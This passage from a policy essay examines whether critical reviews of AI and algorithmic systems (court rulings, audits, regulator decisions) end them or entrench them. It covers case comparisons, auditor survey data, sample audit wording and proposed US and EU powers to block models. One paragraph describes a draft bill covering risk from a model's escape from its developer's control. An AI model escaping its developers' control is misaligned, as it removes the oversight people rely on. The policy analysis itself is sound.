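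| Bunnings | Partly | No | No | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Firmer legal basis, no known growth |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Repair |
| GPT-5.5 safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Repair and release |
| Essex Police | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Resumed, too early to say |
| X's training on European posts | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Constraint |
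| Facial recognition sold to American police | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Constraint |
| SyRI | Mostly | Partly | No | None tried | No | Yes | No | Withdrawal, similar profiling continued |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Faded | Withdrawal |
| Rite Aid | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Withdrawal, then a ban |

Whether a deployment had a clear sponsor matches the outcomes best. Deployments continued in six of the seven cases with a clear sponsor, and ended or shrank in all four where sponsorship was missing or had faded. London's police commissioner, Mark Rowley, is an obvious sponsor. In June 2026 he said that policing would fail unless it could use technology to keep pace with criminals (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026).

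This match could be circular, because it is easy to decide that a system had no sponsor once somebody has dropped it. Some more convincing evidence predates the adverse findings. Dutch agencies had stopped asking for SyRI projects before the court ruled, and the Met had announced regular use of live facial recognition before *Bridges*. The exception is X, which presumably wanted to keep training on European posts.

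A broader collection of cases also suggests that a system's usefulness matters. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated government systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand that were canceled, paused or banned. Officials' doubts about effectiveness contributed to 31 of these decisions, more than any other factor. Civil society criticism contributed to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Most cases had more than one cause.

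### Testing the other conditions

In *Bridges*, a curable fault led to entrenchment, but SyRI was not entrenched even though its faults were mostly curable too. A curable fault gives the deployer a chance to fix the system and keep using it, but this happens only if someone wants to do it.

A fault that is hard to cure doesn't always end a system quickly. Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview AI £7.5 million. Clearview's product depends on its database of faces, and the company argues that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Rather than delete the data, Clearview has disputed how far British law reaches, an issue the Court of Appeal was due to hear in October 2026 (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*). The campaign group Privacy International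 replies that working for foreign police doesn't exempt Clearview from the law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

Asking whether a system should exist helps its critics only if they have a reasonable chance of winning. The judges in *Bartz* and in the Cologne case on Meta considered the central practice and found it lawful or probably lawful, which gave the companies more support than no ruling on it would have. In the tests of GPT-5.5, reviewers left out the system's purpose, and OpenAI repaired the model and released it. Some critics think this kind of omission is the main problem. *From access and transparency to refusal* (2023) argues that remedies based on access and transparency risk misidentifying where the harm comes from.

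The reviewer's formal power predicts surprisingly little. GPT-5.5 fits the condition, since outside testers couldn't stop it, but *Gender Shades* couldn't stop anyone from selling facial recognition either, and three companies later restricted selling it to the police. The judges in *Bridges* had real power and issued only a declaration. In the model, the outcome depends on r, the chance that somebody will actually stop the system after the repair. The Irish regulator had the same powers over X and Meta, which both wanted to train on Europeans' public posts, but it took X to court, while Meta paused and negotiated. X had already started training, however, so the regulator may have had less time to negotiate.

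Deployers that designed their own remedies had mixed results. The Met wrote the policy that the High Court approved, but Amsterdam corrected its own model and found that the bias had partly reversed. Remedies written by outsiders aren't necessarily stricter. Italy's regulator set nine conditions for ChatGPT, and the service was back within a month.

The later court ruling in the Met's favour strengthened its position immediately. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes Rowley as saying that the use of the technology was "lawful and supported by strong safeguards". Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, thinks the ruling has also strengthened the case for more investment. However, approval wasn't enough to entrench sales to American police, which IBM and Microsoft restricted even after doing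 much better in the repeat audit.

The ability to keep fighting helped OpenAI, which challenged the Italian fine until a court annulled it. But Amazon, IBM and Microsoft could have defended their products for years and chose not to. The challengers' resources matter as well. Johnson and colleagues report that lawyers for Medicaid beneficiaries in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to win a settlement over an algorithm that allocated their clients' care.

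Entrenchment may also depend on how much other work relies on the system, a condition missing from the list. Johnson and colleagues found that organizations abandoned stand-alone products such as chatbots much more easily than software built into a bureaucracy. When courts struck down algorithms for assigning care, officials scrambled to find another way to assign it. Such dependence isn't necessary for entrenchment, though, since most police work would continue if the Met switched off its live cameras.

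### Famous cases and missing ones

People write more about systems that end in scandal or grow despite a lawsuit than about companies that quietly fix a fault and carry on at the same scale. Repair without expansion is therefore probably much more common than it appears from the table.

Even a large collection of cases can't provide a success rate if it includes only one outcome. Redden and colleagues found that critical reviews by government bodies contributed to 12 of the 61 cancellations they studied. The success rate would be 80% if such bodies had criticized 15 systems in total, but 1% if they had criticized 1,200, and the 12 cases are consistent with either total. The 61 also include 18 bans or moratoriums that the researchers coded as pre-emptive, which aren't evidence of how often critics stop a system already in use.

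Johnson and colleagues included surviving systems, but only ones that somebody had campaigned to abolish. Such systems may have worse faults than most, which would make abandonment look more common than it is. Their owners may also be unusually determined to keep them, which would have the opposite effect.

To avoid these problems, researchers would have to start with a list of adverse findings, such as all those a regulator issued over five years, and follow each system regardless of what happened to it. They would also have to rate the seven conditions before learning the outcomes. With 12 cases and seven overlapping conditions, several explanations fit equally well.

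### Expansion that would have come anyway

The same sponsor may cause both the adverse finding and the growth that follows it. For example, a police chief who wants more cameras uses them more often, which makes a lawsuit more likely, and then pays for the legal work and buys more cameras.

The British Transport Police, who police the railways, began a trial of live facial recognition in February 2026, two months before the High Court approved the Met's policy. That ruling can't have caused the trial, although the guidance that followed *Bridges* may have made it easier to plan. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reported in August that no alert had yet led to a confirmed match. The force said it had deliberately set a high threshold. None of the 13 arrests officers made during the deployments came from a match. If the force expands its use of the technology after these results,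 sponsorship will look more important than performance or legal approval.

Public support may also be driving expansion. In a poll that Jaffer describes, 70% of Londoners supported some police use of facial recognition, and more than half said the police should use it only where there was a clear public benefit and strong safeguards. The poll was commissioned by a facial verification company, which had an interest in the subject. If the answers are accurate, they suggest that criticism could still cause growth, because critics who win better safeguards may satisfy people who would otherwise have opposed the cameras.

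### Outcomes that are still changing

Whether a case looks like entrenchment or constraint can depend on when it is checked. In summer 2022, two years after *Bridges*, South Wales Police had paused its use of live facial recognition except for testing, and the case looked like constraint. Three years later it looked like entrenchment. Gender Shades went from repair in 2018 to constraint in 2020. A fair comparison would check every case the same number of years after the adverse finding, but several of these findings are less than two years old.

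It also matters whether we follow the deployer or the supplier, because a product can survive after one deployer drops it. Johnson and colleagues report that the company behind PredPol changed its name to Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software. In 2023 SoundThinking, another police technology company, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property and still maintains versions of the software.

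London's use of facial recognition could soon grow much faster. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reported that the Met planned dozens of fixed cameras in central London, which would scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day. At 200,000 a day, they would scan more faces in three weeks than the Met did in all of 2025. But London, the clearest case of entrenchment in the table, could still become a case of constraint if Parliament passes a strict law or Thompson wins an appeal.

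## How can reviewers avoid giving permission they did not intend?

Reviewers can decide whether to take part, what to examine and how to word their findings, and they sometimes have a say in what happens after they report. These choices can make it harder to present a critical review as approval, although they can't take away a deployment's powerful sponsor or its legal budget. Most of them also mean the reviewer loses access, clients or influence.

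### Refusing to take part

Reviewers can avoid lending a system credibility by declining to review it. In *When not to design, build, or deploy*, written for a computing conference, Biega, Fish and colleagues (2020) asked when researchers should decline to work on a technology at all. They linked this to the broader question of how societies collectively decide what technologies they need and want. An auditor who agrees to measure a system's error rates has arguably let the client answer both questions.

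Companies rarely ask outsiders that broader question. Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022) describes a study of seven sets of ethical principles from technology companies and connected groups. None of the seven called for as much scrutiny of business decisions as of design decisions. The employees responsible for ethics often can't stop a sale. Some of the critics surveyed in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2019) go further and argue that justice requires addressing the social causes of a problem rather than optimizing around them.

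Refusal probably works better when a whole profession does it. In 2020, the American Institute of Architects barred its members from designing spaces for executions or prolonged solitary confinement, 17 years after a campaign for the ban began, according to Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023). A client can easily replace one architect who refuses, but has more trouble if many do. AI auditors are much less organized than architects.

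Without that kind of solidarity, refusing may hand the work to a more lenient reviewer. X, for example, changed auditors after FTI Consulting gave it relatively critical opinions. Suppose a strict auditor would find all five faults in the housing office's fraud software and a lenient one would find two. If the strict auditor refuses and the lenient one accepts, the office still gets its audit, but three faults that affect claimants go unfixed.

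Refusal also produces no measurements. Amsterdam overrode the Participation Council's objection to its welfare algorithm but dropped the algorithm after its own pilot went badly. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* argues that research of this kind can serve as a rebuttal by showing what technology can't do.

Reviewers can also turn down the contract and test the system from outside, which is how Buolamwini and Gebru did their testing for *Gender Shades*. This keeps reviewers independent, but they see less of how the system works. Refusing altogether makes the most sense when no test result could change the reviewer's mind about the system and the reviewer can publicly explain the refusal.

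### Asking whether anyone needs the system

A less drastic option is to take part only if the review covers the system's purpose. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) propose that auditors ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision.

In the housing case, the auditor would have to ask what the office would do without the software, and whether random checks of claims would find as much fraud. The auditor would also read the contract to see whether the office could drop the vendor without losing essential data. Checking this before the office signs could prevent a mundane kind of entrenchment.

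Ragnedda and Ruiu's main example is software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill White ones, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The example is a good reason for auditors to check what a system predicts. It is less useful for deciding whether a system should exist, because researchers found the fault by examining the software, and a better prediction target would have fixed much of it.

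Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors shouldn't make public policy, but argue that whoever set the system's objective made a policy choice. They want the audit to record who that was and what alternatives they considered. They think existing impact assessments and procurement reviews could include these questions without a new agency.

The system might also pass, as the central practices did in *Bartz* and in the Cologne case on Meta. If it passed a power test, its deployer could advertise that outsiders had found it necessary. Auditors can reduce this risk by reporting who made the decision and which alternatives they compared, without adding their own verdict.

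### What can auditors insist on?

An auditor under contract needs the client's agreement for most conditions. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) gives some idea of how often auditors get that agreement. The researchers listed 438 people at 189 organizations with some role in AI auditing and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They also received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit.

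Of the 43 auditors who answered a question about what they needed but didn't have, 28 (65%) lacked a commitment from the client to deal with problems by a set time, 23 (53%) couldn't require changes before deployment, and 16 (37%) couldn't publish a report. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that nobody made.

The 43 respondents were volunteers, mostly from the United States, and even a random sample of that size would give the 65% a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The survey also predates New York's hiring audits and the EU's platform audits, which gave some auditors a firmer position. Still, the results suggest that many auditors had little control over what happened to their findings.

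The right to publish may be the most valuable condition, because 89% of respondents agreed that companies act on ethical problems only under public pressure. 82% thought the law should require companies to disclose at least the key results of an audit. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven provided any documentation and four linked to results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements. Cathy O'Neil, whose firm audited the hiring software company HireVue, said that clients "simply won't hire me" if disclosure is a condition.

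A law would solve O'Neil's problem, because clients couldn't avoid disclosure by choosing a more discreet auditor. Publishing doesn't seem to harm auditors' reputations, at least. Everyone whom several respondents named as among the best in the field had published at least one audit. (That may be partly because publishing is how people hear about an auditor.)

Auditors could also limit how clients quote them. The hiring software company pymetrics marketed a study of its product as a "third-party audit", although it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Many researchers objected in an open letter. A contract could require the client to say who paid for the audit, link to the full report and quote its conclusion in full. It could also let the auditor publicly correct misleading claims. OpenAI's published contract terms instead require outside testers to get the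 company's approval for what they write.

Such a clause is useful only if the auditor is willing to enforce it against a paying client, and it doesn't bind anyone else. The High Court stated the limits of its Thompson ruling, but London's police commissioner still read it more broadly. A clear statement of scope still helps anyone who wants to correct the record. The Irish regulator said it hadn't approved LinkedIn's training, so any claim that it did is easy to refute. A similar statement about Meta might have given the Cologne judges less to rely on.

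### Rewriting a conclusion

Suppose the housing auditor's first draft ends like this:

> The software performs broadly as intended. We identified five areas for improvement, all of which the office can address. Once it has done so, claimants can have confidence in the system.

The office could put any of these sentences in its next budget request. The last one promises approval in advance, before anybody has checked the repairs. The auditor could write this instead:

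> Nobody has measured how often this software flags innocent claimants, so we can't say whether it works. The office can correct the five faults listed below, but doing so wouldn't show that it should use the software, because nobody has compared the software with random checks. No correction would let the software tell fraud from an honest mistake, because the office's records contain nothing about intent. We examined version 3 on housing claims, at 20,000 claims a year. Our findings don't cover other benefits, later versions or larger numbers of claims, and they lapse on December 31, 2027.

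The new version puts each limit in the same sentence as the finding it applies to, so the office can't quote the finding fairly without the limit. A press officer could still cut the second sentence after "below", but anyone who looked up the original would see what was missing. If the office doubles the number of claims it scores, it can't cite the audit as support for the increase.

The sentence about intent matters because a list of only fixable faults looks like approval once the deployer has fixed them. But auditors should be careful about calling a fault unfixable. Microsoft removed most of its errors on darker-skinned women in about a year, so an auditor who had called that gap permanent would have been wrong. The claim about intent is safer because it depends on what the records contain, not on how good the software is.

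This wording may, however, lead the office to hire a gentler auditor next time. If the auditor had measured the error rates and found them low, they should say so plainly in the conclusion, since obscuring a good result with disclaimers would also mislead readers.

### Keeping a review from going stale

A developer can release a different version from the one that outsiders tested, as happened with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.5. Testers could set a condition that the developer not call a fault fixed until they have rerun their own test on the version being released. Rerunning the test would take time that developers may not want to give.

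Rare errors make retesting even harder. Before its pause, the Essex police system raised about one false alert per 650,000 faces. If errors were independent, testers would have to scan nearly two million faces without a false alert to be 95% confident that the repaired system did better.

Reviewers can also state when their findings expire. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, an essay on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, suggests approving a system only for a stated use and on conditions such as quarterly audits and a working appeals process. Ragnedda and Ruiu want a new assessment after any serious incident or material change to the system. That suits AI models better than a fixed expiry date, because a model may be replaced before the date arrives. OpenAI, for example, replaced GPT-6 Astra after about two months.

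Whether repeated audits restrain a deployer depends on which results count. Suppose a biased hiring tool undergoes four independent audits and has an even chance of passing each one. If a single failure ends its use, the tool has about a 6% chance of surviving all four. If the vendor can advertise any pass and keep quiet about the failures, the vendor has about a 94% chance of getting at least one pass to advertise. More frequent audits also mean more fees, which could make an auditor reluctant to upset the client.

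Tracking repairs publicly would help with recommendations that nobody carries out. *Who Audits the Auditors?* mentions two possible models, food safety inspections that anyone can read and airline safety audits that only vetted organizations can see. But a tracker can be misleading, because "four of five repairs complete" sounds impressive even if the unfinished repair is the most important one. The housing office's tracker would be more informative if it also showed whether wrongful investigations had fallen.

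A reviewer can recommend narrowing or ending a system's use, as well as repairing the system. ICLR Blogposts proposes a rule that if one group's false positive rate is more than 20% higher than other groups', nobody should deploy the system without an explicit written justification. Amsterdam's first model would have failed this test, because its false positive rate was about 70% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones. But a city that wanted the system could always write a justification. A stricter rule would stop the use of a failed system until an outsider had retested it, which fits the argument in *Saving Face* about failed audits. Regulators can go further, as the FTC did when it made Rite Aid delete its images and algorithms.

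### Would the power to stop a model help?

Most of these measures depend on the client's consent. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would let the US government block dangerous AI models, but none of the bills is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department.

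| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| Standard before release | Government approval | Government safety standards | No binding federal safety standards |
| What a developer could cite afterward | The approval | Having met the standards | A favorable report by the verifier |

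The bottom row is a guess about how developers would behave, but it shows why the power to stop a model doesn't prevent unintended permission. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could truthfully say that the government had approved its model. If the model later caused harm that nobody had tested for, the approval might still count in the developer's favor.

An emergency power creates no certificate because the government uses it only when it sees a danger. The SAFE AI Act would include such a power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But people can read approval into a decision not to use the power, as the Cologne judges arguably did with the Irish regulator's decision.

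Lawmakers could deal with both problems by making clear that neither approval nor inaction protects a developer from being sued. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a commentary on a policy blueprint, argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, is what would give a developer's other obligations consequences. It adds that the blueprint states this only as a principle and that the hardest part is turning it into a workable standard.

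A high threshold for blocking a model can look like permission for everything below it. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would have let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

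Federal approval would also carry more weight if it prevented states from objecting. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

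All of them would need capable testers. The Institute for Security and Technology says a requirement to pass tests before release binds developers only as far as the testing agency can keep up with new models. Because there are roughly five frontier developers, it thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, defends private verifiers on the grounds that the necessary tests don't exist yet and somebody has to develop them quickly. If that is right, an official approval in the next few years would suggest more certainty than the tests could support.

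Timing is also a problem, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency power would be available almost immediately. Meanwhile, the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. O'Neil's experience suggests that developers who choose their own auditors can avoid the strict ones.

These bills also wouldn't help the housing auditor. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than a program for scoring benefit claims needs (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

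Since August, the European Commission has been able to enforce Articles 92 and 93 of the EU's AI Act, which let it evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 93 also lets the Commission settle a case. If a developer of one of the riskiest models offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The developer could then be fined for breaking the commitment, which gives it a reason to make the repairs. But it would also have an official statement to quote, which Meta did not get from the Irish regulator. To avoid implying broader approval, the Commission could name the model version and the risk it examined, and list the changes that would make it reopen the case.
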